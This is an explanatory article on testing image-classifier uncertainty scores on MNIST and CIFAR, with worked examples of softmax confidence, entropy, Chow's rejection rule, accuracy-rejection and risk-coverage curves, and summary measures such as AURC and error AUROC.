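# Testing classifier uncertainty on MNIST and CIFAR with rejection curves, calibration error and out-of-distribution detection

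## The classifiers, datasets and uncertainty scores under test

An image classifier assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or kinds of animals and vehicles, based on its pixels. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which also output a probability for every class on the list. People who rely on a classifier want to know which of its predictions to trust. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by machine and can pass a doubtful zip code to a human reader. To pick out the doubtful zip codes, the post office needs an uncertainty score, a number attached to each prediction that should be higher for less certain predictions.

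Researchers have proposed many uncertainty scores, and they commonly test them on two families of small images, MNIST and CIFAR, in three ways. They discard the predictions with the highest scores and check whether the rest are more accurate. They compare the classifier's probabilities with how often it is right. They also give it images from another dataset and check whether the score rises.

### From logits to probabilities

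The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its probability, $\max_k p_k$, is the confidence of the prediction. With three classes and logits 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 changes the probabilities to 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, which raises the confidence from 84% to 98% without changing the predicted class. The outputs are positive and sum to one, as probabilities must, but this does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.98 are right 98% of the time.

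Training can push the logits up in this way. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pointed out that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, they found that the average confidence of LeNet, a small five-layer network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction than the ones that first raised this concern.

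A different problem is high confidence far from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a theorem that explains how this can happen in networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, t)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes linearly with $\alpha$. Unless two classes have identical slopes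 in that region, for almost every $x$ the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1, even though there is no training data nearby.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. But the 91% on noise occurred within that range, so the bound on pixel values does not remove the problem.

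Softmax confidence can help separate correct predictions from wrong ones even when it overstates the chance of being right. In the experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, but correct predictions tended to score higher.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Test images | Test images per class |
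|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey, handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, grey, clothing, shoes and bags | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour, animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour, animals, plants, people, objects and scenes | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

MNIST comes from two collections of handwritten digits held by the US standards institute NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' digits are much cleaner. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe mixing the two collections in equal parts and using different writers for the training and test images. The first 5,000 test images come from the employees' collection and are easier than the last 5,000, so testing on only part of the file can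 give a different error rate from testing on all of it. The results they list range from 12% error for a linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks in 2012. The lower rate amounts to 23 mistakes in the whole test set, so there are few errors for an uncertainty score to detect.

Fashion-MNIST is a harder replacement for MNIST in the same format. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, shrank product photographs from the online shop Zalando to small grey images in ten classes, from T-shirts to ankle boots. A program written for MNIST needs only a new download address to run on them. One support vector machine, a classifier older than deep networks, reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings.

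The two CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of a larger collection, 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky, who created them with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are mutually exclusive: "automobile" includes sedans, "truck" includes only big trucks, and pickup trucks appear in neither. CIFAR-100 sorts its hundred classes into 20 groups such as fish, trees and household furniture. Its finer classes make CIFAR-100 much harder to classify. Hendrycks and Gimpel's residual networks misclassified 4.96% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 20.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

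These datasets are popular largely because they are convenient. Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's success to its size, which lets researchers check an idea quickly, and to the software libraries that include it. Fast training matters more in uncertainty research than elsewhere, because some methods require training the same network several times. Precedent also contributed, as Hendrycks and Gimpel built their computer-vision tasks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and offered the tasks and metrics as a standard for others to pursue. The shared image formats also help with the third test, out-of-distribution detection, because an MNIST classifier can take Fashion-MNIST images without resizing, and a CIFAR-10 classifier can take CIFAR-100 images.

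### Three scores

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the confidence:

$$u_{\text{conf}} = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

It depends on the top class alone. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred.

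One minus confidence and entropy can rank images differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.60. One minus confidence is then 0.40, but the entropy depends on how the remaining 0.40 is distributed. It is 0.67 if one other class has all of it and 1.55 if the other nine classes share it equally. An image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 on two classes has an entropy of 0.69, so it is more uncertain than the evenly shared case by confidence but less uncertain by entropy. With only two classes, the two scores always give the same order.

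Neither score indicates why the model is unsure, and the literature distinguishes two reasons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from the learner's incomplete knowledge of that process. More training data can reduce only the epistemic part. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives sensor noise and disagreement among human labellers as examples of aleatoric uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats and would improve with more pictures of them.

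These examples make the boundary look firmer than it is. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its features. A CIFAR thumbnail may be too coarse to tell a cat from a dog, and more thumbnails will not settle that case, but a sharper photograph of the same animal might.

To measure the epistemic part, researchers need more than one set of probabilities per image. Suppose that $M$ versions of a network, all plausible given the training data, produce distributions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ with average $\bar p$. The mutual information between label and model is

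$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The entropy of the average stands for total uncertainty, the average of the entropies for the aleatoric part, and the difference for the epistemic part. The name comes from a second reading of the formula: $I$ is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label on learning which version of the model is the right one.

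If there are two classes and two versions both give 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. Both predictions mark the image as ambiguous. If one version gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, the average is still 0.5 and 0.5, with entropy 0.69, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.06. The mutual information is then 0.64 because the two predictions are confident but contradictory. Mutual information is also close to zero when all versions make the same confident mistake, so it fails to flag such errors.

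### Where the probabilities come from

The formula for an uncertainty score can be chosen separately from the method that produces the probabilities, and Gillis and Trappenberg organise their survey around this distinction. Any method that produces several probability distributions per image can be used to compute all three scores.

A single network runs once per image and gives one distribution, which is enough to compute entropy and one minus confidence. Mutual information is always zero here, because it measures disagreement between distributions and there is only one.

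Monte Carlo dropout produces several distributions from one trained network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off afterwards, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same image through the network $T$ times with different units missing, and average the results. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to how plausible each is given the data. In their best-known illustration, a LeNet trained on MNIST classified twelve images of a digit 1 at successive stages of rotation. It classified the first five as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. Over 100 passes per image, the probabilities for the middle images could scatter across the whole range from 0 to 1, a spread that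 a single softmax output would not show. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty because the networks produced by dropping units all stay close to one solution, and the dropout rate affects the size of the estimated uncertainty.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train each network on the full training set, but with different random starting weights and the images in a different order. The default is five networks, and the prediction is the average of their probabilities. Networks with different starting weights tend to reach different solutions, and Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the method's strong benchmark results to this variety. They also cite work in which the advantage narrows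 once the individual networks have well-calibrated probabilities. Five networks require five times as much computation as one, both for training and for classifying each image.

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and adds the uncertainty afterwards. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the steps. Training has found weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ at a minimum of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Around that point one places a Gaussian distribution over the weights,

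$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}$ the matrix of second derivatives. In directions where the loss curves steeply the data pin the weights down and the Gaussian is narrow; where the loss is flat it is wide. The matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, a trillion for a network with a million, so practitioners simplify it or treat only the last layer this way. Predictions come from sampling weights and averaging the softmax outputs, or from a closed-form approximation that needs no sampling. The samples also provide the disagreement that mutual information requires. The last-layer version treats the features that the earlier layers compute as certain, even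 for an image unlike any in training.

### Judging a score without a true value

No dataset records the correct uncertainty for an image. A test image comes with one label, and a confidence of 0.8 is neither right nor wrong on a single case. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues name this as the difficulty in evaluating such estimates, and Hofman and colleagues note that researchers therefore judge uncertainty measures through the tasks they serve. The three tests put three questions to a score:

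- Does it rank errors? Wrong predictions should have higher scores than right ones. Only the order matters, and any of the scores above can take part.
- Do its numbers match frequencies? Of all predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. This question applies to probabilities. An entropy of 1.55 has no frequency to match.
- Does it rise on foreign images? A digit classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of a sandal, so its score there should be higher than on digits.

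Ten invented predictions are enough to work through the arithmetic of the first two by hand:

| Prediction | Confidence | One minus confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | right |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | right |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | right |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | right |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.40 | right |
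| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | wrong |

Seven of the ten predictions in the table are correct, an accuracy of 70%. Two of the three errors, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.55, have high uncertainty scores, as they should. The third has a confidence of 0.97, and only two predictions have a lower uncertainty score. Squaring every confidence would turn 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.55 into 0.30. This would change how closely the confidences match the observed accuracy, but the ranking of the predictions would stay the same.

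## Accuracy when uncertain predictions are rejected

A post office that passes doubtful zip codes to a human reader must decide how much doubt justifies the extra work. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied how to design machines that read worn or badly printed characters. Chow considered two goals: the lowest expected loss, given a loss for the consequences of each decision, and the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. This work led to Chow's rule for abstaining, which also explains why researchers test an uncertainty score by rejecting the predictions with the highest scores.

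### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer for image $x$ is wrong. Answering then costs $r(x)$ on average and abstaining always costs $c$, so the cheapest policy is:

$$\text{answer if } r(x) < c, \qquad \text{abstain if } r(x) > c$$

If having a person read a zip code costs a fifth as much as misdelivering a letter, then $c = 0.2$, and the machine should read only zip codes it has more than an 80% chance of getting right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of $c$ to point out that the rule does not require exact probabilities, since the machine should read the zip code whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96.

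In many applications, it isn't obvious how large a penalty to assign to abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands the car back to its driver. An engineer can instead cap the error rate among the answers and answer as many images as possible, or fix the share of images to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both formulations have the same kind of solution as the cost model. The classifier answers when $r(x)$ is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when they are equal. The penalty, error cap or required share only determines the threshold.

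Rejecting images in order of their error probability $r(x)$, highest first, minimizes the expected number of errors for any given number of answers. Suppose a classifier answers an image with an error probability of 0.3 and rejects one with an error probability of 0.1. Swapping the two keeps the number of answers the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2. The same kind of swap lowers expected errors whenever an answered image has a higher error probability than a rejected one.

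A score only has to rank images in the same order as $r(x)$, which is unknown for real images. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score. Geifman and El-Yaniv defend softmax confidence on similar grounds. They argue that rejection uses only the ranking of softmax outputs, so it avoids some researchers' objection to treating those outputs as probabilities.

The ranking gets worse when the probabilities are wrong by different amounts for different images. If a network's ship predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time and its cat predictions with the same confidence are right 70% of the time, a single threshold treats them the same, although the cat predictions are three times as likely to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections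 when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Drawing the curve

An accuracy-rejection curve shows what happens to accuracy as the classifier abstains on more and more images. Drawing one takes a test set of $n$ labelled images and four steps:

1. Classify every image, and record its uncertainty score and an error indicator $e$, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.
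2. Sort the images from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For each $k$ from 0 to $n-1$, set aside the first $k$ images and compute the accuracy on the rest:

$$A_k = 1 - \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{m=k+1}^{n} e_{(m)}$$

4. Plot $A_k$ against the rejection rate $k/n$.

Here $e_{(m)}$ is the error indicator of the $m$-th image in the sorted list. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on reasoning by several AI agents, gives this form of the formula and stops at $k = n-1$, because no predictions are left to score after $n$ rejections.

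The table applies these steps to the ten invented predictions, with one minus confidence as the score. The last column shows the accuracy if all three errors had the highest scores.

| Rejected | Last prediction rejected | Right among retained | Accuracy | Selective risk | Accuracy, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.55, wrong | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
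| 2 | 0.60, right | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.70, wrong | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80, right | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.85, right | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.90, right | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.95, right | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.97, wrong | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.98, right | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.86 over the first three rejections, because two of them remove errors. The one remaining error has a confidence of 0.97. The next four rejections all remove correct predictions, so the error's share of the remaining predictions grows from one in seven to one in three, and accuracy falls to 0.67. The eighth rejection removes the error, and accuracy rises to 1.

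The size of each step follows from the formula for $A_k$:

$$A_{k+1} - A_k = \frac{A_k - a}{n-k-1}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the newly rejected prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Rejecting an error raises accuracy, and rejecting a right answer lowers it unless it is already 1. The steps grow as fewer images remain. With 10,000 test images, the first rejection moves the curve by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

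A rejection curve needs a rule for ordering images with tied scores. Ties are common on easy datasets because computers store probabilities with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence of 0.99999999 rounds to exactly 1. Many sorting programs leave tied images in file order, so the curve then depends on the order of the test file. This matters on MNIST because the two halves of the test file differ in difficulty.

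A fairer convention is to average over all orders of the tied images. If $s$ of $m$ tied predictions are correct and $j$ of the $m$ are kept, the expected number of correct predictions among those kept is $js/m$. Suppose predictions 8 and 9 both had a confidence of 0.65. After two rejections, the accuracy would be 7/8 or 6/8, depending on which of them was rejected first, and the curve should show the average, 0.81.

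A score with few distinct values gives a rejection curve with few points. Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, warns that joining these points with straight lines overestimates performance. Suppose a score sorts ten images into five certain ones, all classified correctly, and five uncertain ones, three of them misclassified. Accuracy is 0.70 with no rejection and 1 when the classifier rejects all the uncertain images. A straight line between these points gives 0.85 at a rejection rate of 25%. Rejecting half of the uncertain images at random gives the same rejection rate, but it leaves 7.5 images on average, 1.5 of them misclassified, so the accuracy is only 0.80.

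### The same curve as risk and coverage

Many papers plot a risk-coverage curve instead. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell$ be the loss on an image, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Coverage is one minus the rejection rate, and with this loss selective risk is one minus accuracy, so turning one plot upside down gives the other. Rejecting three predictions in the example gives a coverage of 0.7 and a risk of 0.14. The risk form also works with other losses, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends using them for tasks where accuracy is a poor measure, such as labelling every pixel of an image.

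Geifman and El-Yaniv drew risk-coverage curves for VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, which reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To get a guarantee on the error rate, they also searched for a rejection threshold on one half of the test images, using a bound from the binomial distribution that fails with probability at most 0.1%, and measured the results on the other half. For a target error of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.86% wrong. The measured error stayed below the bound in all six settings they tried.

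About 6.5% of all predictions were wrong. Rejecting 21% of the images removed roughly nine tenths of these errors, but nearly three quarters of the rejected predictions were right.

The same experiment compared confidence with a Monte Carlo dropout score, which is the variance of the top class's output over repeated passes. The curves were almost identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, confidence was better. At 60% coverage it gave an error of 10%, against more than 20% for dropout.

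### Comparing classifiers by their curves

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) introduced the curve under its present name in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*. They wanted to test the common assumption that the best classifier without rejection is also the best with it. They worked on microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Microarray studies often have fewer than a hundred samples to learn from, and a doctor may prefer no prediction to an unreliable one.

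They compared five classifiers: linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, two support vector machines and a random forest. Most of the data were artificial, with two classes, 20 informative features and 380 features of pure noise. The training sets had 50, 100 or 200 samples and the test sets 10,000. For some experiments they estimated the parameters of the artificial data from real cancer studies, and they also used real data from studies of colon, lymphoid and breast cancer. They varied the rejection region in 500 steps of 0.2% and distinguished three relations between a pair of curves:

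- **Crossing:** one classifier is better at low rejection rates and the other at high ones.
- **Diverging:** the curves nearly coincide without rejection and separate as it increases.
- **Evenly spaced:** the gap stays about the same throughout.

In one experiment, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate without rejection and a random forest 85%, but the forest was more accurate at 50% rejection. Across 90 experiments on artificial data, Nadeem and colleagues counted crossing curves in 43, diverging curves in 64 and evenly spaced curves in 22. The counts add up to more than 90 because five classifiers form ten pairs, so one experiment can show several of these relations.

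The counts are rough because the definitions rest on phrases such as "almost overlap" with no numerical limit. The study also used no images or neural networks. Still, it found dozens of crossings, and one is enough to refute the assumption.

The choice of classifier from the plot depends on the user's requirement. Someone who needs a certain accuracy reads across the plot at that height and picks the classifier that reaches it with the least rejection. Someone who can accept a certain rejection rate reads up the plot at that rate and picks the highest curve. When curves cross, the two requirements can lead to different choices.

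### Thresholds on confidence and on the share rejected

The horizontal axis of an accuracy-rejection curve is the share of images rejected. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used a confidence threshold $\tau$ as the axis and plotted accuracy on the images whose confidence exceeded it. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, object that such plots cannot fairly compare models with different temperatures. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so a temperature of one half doubles them. In the earlier example with three classes, doubling the logits raised the confidence from 84% to 98%, so a threshold of 90% would reject the prediction before the doubling and accept it afterwards.

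Squaring the confidences of the ten predictions has a similar effect. Their order stays the same, so the accuracy-rejection curve does too, but the results at a fixed threshold change:

| Threshold on confidence | Retained, original values | Accuracy | Retained, squared values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 10 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.86 |
| at least 0.8 | 7 | 0.86 | 5 | 0.80 |
| at least 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.75 |

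At a threshold of 0.5 the squared values look much better, and at 0.8 they look worse. Both differences arise because the two versions reject different numbers of images, and neither reflects how well the score separates errors from right answers.

Ashukha and colleagues describe accuracy-rejection curves as less sensitive to temperature, but the curves can still depend on it. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 on two classes, and another has 0.73 on one class and 0.03 on each of nine others. The first has the higher confidence. Halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.985, so the second image now ranks higher.

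A threshold on confidence is still the right choice for applying Chow's rule when the penalty for rejecting a prediction is known. It then tests both the ranking of predictions and the accuracy of their probabilities, whereas a threshold on the share of predictions rejected mostly tests the ranking.

A working system also needs a fixed threshold, because it must decide on each image as it arrives and cannot sort a whole test set first. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. To answer 90% of images, one sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of confidence in a held-out sample. The system will reject close to 10% of new images only if they resemble the sample.

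Some methods do not yield a whole curve from one network. SelectiveNet, which Pugnana and colleagues include among their 18 methods, trains the classifier and its abstention mechanism together for a chosen coverage. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that changing the rejection rate of such a method can require retraining it completely, so a finely spaced curve may take many training runs.

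### Reading a curve

The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy with no images rejected. If two uncertainty scores are used on the same predictions, their curves start at the same point, and any later gap comes from the scores. Curves for different classifiers usually start at different heights, and the more accurate classifier can keep the higher curve even if its score is useless. For example, a classifier with 98% accuracy that rejects images at random stays at about 98%. One that starts at 90% and reaches 97% after rejecting a fifth of the images has a far better score, but its curve is lower over that whole range.

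Random rejection gives a nearly flat line at the starting accuracy. A curve below that line means the classifier is rejecting its better predictions first. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, classifies uncertainty scores that produce such a curve as harmful. This can happen in practice. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026) used 99 small datasets and found that the uncertainty of single decision trees correlated negatively with their errors in 29% of cases.

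At the other extreme, a perfect order rejects every error before any right answer. For a starting accuracy $A_0$ and a rejection rate $\rho$, it gives

$$A(\rho) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{A_0}{1-\rho}\right)$$

and reaches 1 at $\rho = 1 - A_0$. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy would get there after rejecting 5% of the images. For the MNIST committee with 23 mistakes it would take 23 rejections out of 10,000, so a plot that runs from 0 to 100% squeezes the interesting part into a sliver at the left edge.

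No real score is likely to reach the perfect curve. If ten ambiguous images each have an error probability of 0.3, about three of the predictions will be wrong, but the images don't contain the information needed to identify which ones. The gap below the perfect curve therefore comes partly from faults in the score and partly from randomness that no score could remove.

The slope of the rejection curve depends on how accurate the classifier is on the images rejected at that point. If a classifier is right on 95% of all images but on only half of the most uncertain 1%, rejecting that 1% raises accuracy by about 0.45 percentage points. The curve flattens where the classifier is about as accurate on the rejected images as on the remaining ones, and it falls where the classifier is more accurate on the rejected images.

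*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) takes steadily rising curves as a sign that a score works, but also calls the curves a coarse visual tool that does not permit rigorous statistical comparison. This is partly because the curves are noisy at high rejection rates. If the true accuracy on the retained images is 99%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 images, 0.3 with 1,000 and 1 with 100. Rejecting 99% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set leaves 100 images, so one confident mistake or one wrong label lowers the curve by a percentage point. Dips in a curve and crossings between curves can therefore be due to chance at such high rejection rates.

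When two curves really do cross, the best measure depends on the rejection rate. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) point out in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* that this makes the choice subjective, so they use the area under the curve to choose. A post office that can check 5% of its letters by hand can compare the curves at 5% instead. Large differences are also rarer than single plots suggest. Across 44 datasets of images and tables, Pugnana and colleagues found no method that was clearly best among the 18 they tested, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

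The accuracy plotted on the curve also doesn't account for how many images the classifier answers. In the example, accuracy is 1 after eight rejections, but only two answers remain. Hendrickx and colleagues describe an alternative by Condessa and co-workers, which measures the share of images that the classifier either accepts and gets right or rejects and would have got wrong. In the example, this share is 0.8 after three rejections and 0.5 after eight.

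### When rejection removes a class

Accuracy weights all retained images equally, so it can rise because the classifier is rejecting one class. In *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, Hasler and Fischer (2024) construct an example with 80 samples representing ill people and 160 representing healthy people. Accuracy barely changes until the classifier has rejected about 70% of the samples, then rises steeply. The counts for each class show that it rises because many healthy people mislabelled as ill are rejected, while the correctly identified ill people remain.

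The danger is greater when the rare class is also the uncertain one. Consider an invented test on 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill:

| | Ill, labelled ill | Ill, labelled healthy | Healthy, labelled ill | Healthy, labelled healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 30 | 20 | 10 | 940 | 97.0% |
| The 900 retained | 0 | 5 | 0 | 895 | 99.4% |

Rejecting the 100 most uncertain predictions raises accuracy by more than two points, but the classifier now labels everyone healthy.

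Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, propose plotting two other measures against the share of accepted samples. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ as the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives among the accepted samples,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

In the invented test, precision starts at 30/40, or 75%, and becomes undefined once rejection leaves no positive predictions. Recall falls from 30/50, or 60%, to zero. Fischer and Wollstadt found a milder form of this effect in real data, including 147 adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. When they kept only the classifier's most certain predictions, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell.

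These curves can also mislead because they leave out the rejected samples. A classifier that rejects 49 of the 50 ill people and correctly labels the last one has a recall of 100%. Readers therefore need the number of rejections in each class alongside the curve, and Pugnana and colleagues include the class distribution of rejected images among their criteria. To address the problem, Hasler and Fischer plot all the combinations of true and predicted class as stacked bands, which show both the errors and how each class shrinks as samples are rejected.

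MNIST and CIFAR have roughly equal classes, so accuracy is a reasonable measure before any rejection. Rejecting predictions can upset this balance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so rejecting 20% of the test set could remove 20 classes entirely.

If some errors are worse than others, the ranking itself can also account for their severity. In the general form that Franc and colleagues use, $r(x)$ is the expected loss of the prediction, not just its probability of being wrong. Suppose that missing an illness has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A prediction of "healthy" with a 5% chance of illness then has an expected loss of 0.5, and a prediction of "ill" with a 30% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 0.3. The classifier should reject the "healthy" prediction first, even though its confidence is 95% and the other's is 70%.

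## Reducing a rejection curve to one number

A benchmark that tests a dozen uncertainty scores on several datasets produces dozens of rejection curves, many of which cross, so researchers often reduce each curve to a single number. The table gives four such numbers for the ten invented predictions, along with the values for a perfect order and a random order at the same accuracy of 70%.

| Measure | Ten predictions | Perfect order | Random order (average) | Better when |
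|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.300 | lower |
| Excess AURC | 0.122 | 0 | 0.235 | lower |
| Error AUROC | 0.714 | 1 | 0.5 | higher |
| AUGRC | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.150 | lower |

### Four definitions

Sort the $N$ test images from the most confident prediction to the least, so that rank 1 is the most confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the classifier answers the $k$ most confident images, its selective risk is $R_k$. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of these risks:

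$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

In the example, the ten selective risks average 0.187. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged in the same way, is one minus AURC.

A classifier that makes errors cannot reach an AURC of zero, because the curve must include those errors as coverage rises to 100%. Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ordering. Here the perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.122. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed both measures in 2018 and meant the subtraction to remove the effect of accuracy.

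Error AUROC doesn't depend on coverage. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one wrong and one right prediction, in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty score. The example has three wrong and seven right predictions, which form 21 pairs. The wrong prediction with confidence 0.55 is less confident than all seven right ones, the one with 0.70 is less confident than six, and the one with 0.97 is less confident than two. Error AUROC is therefore 15/21, or 0.714.

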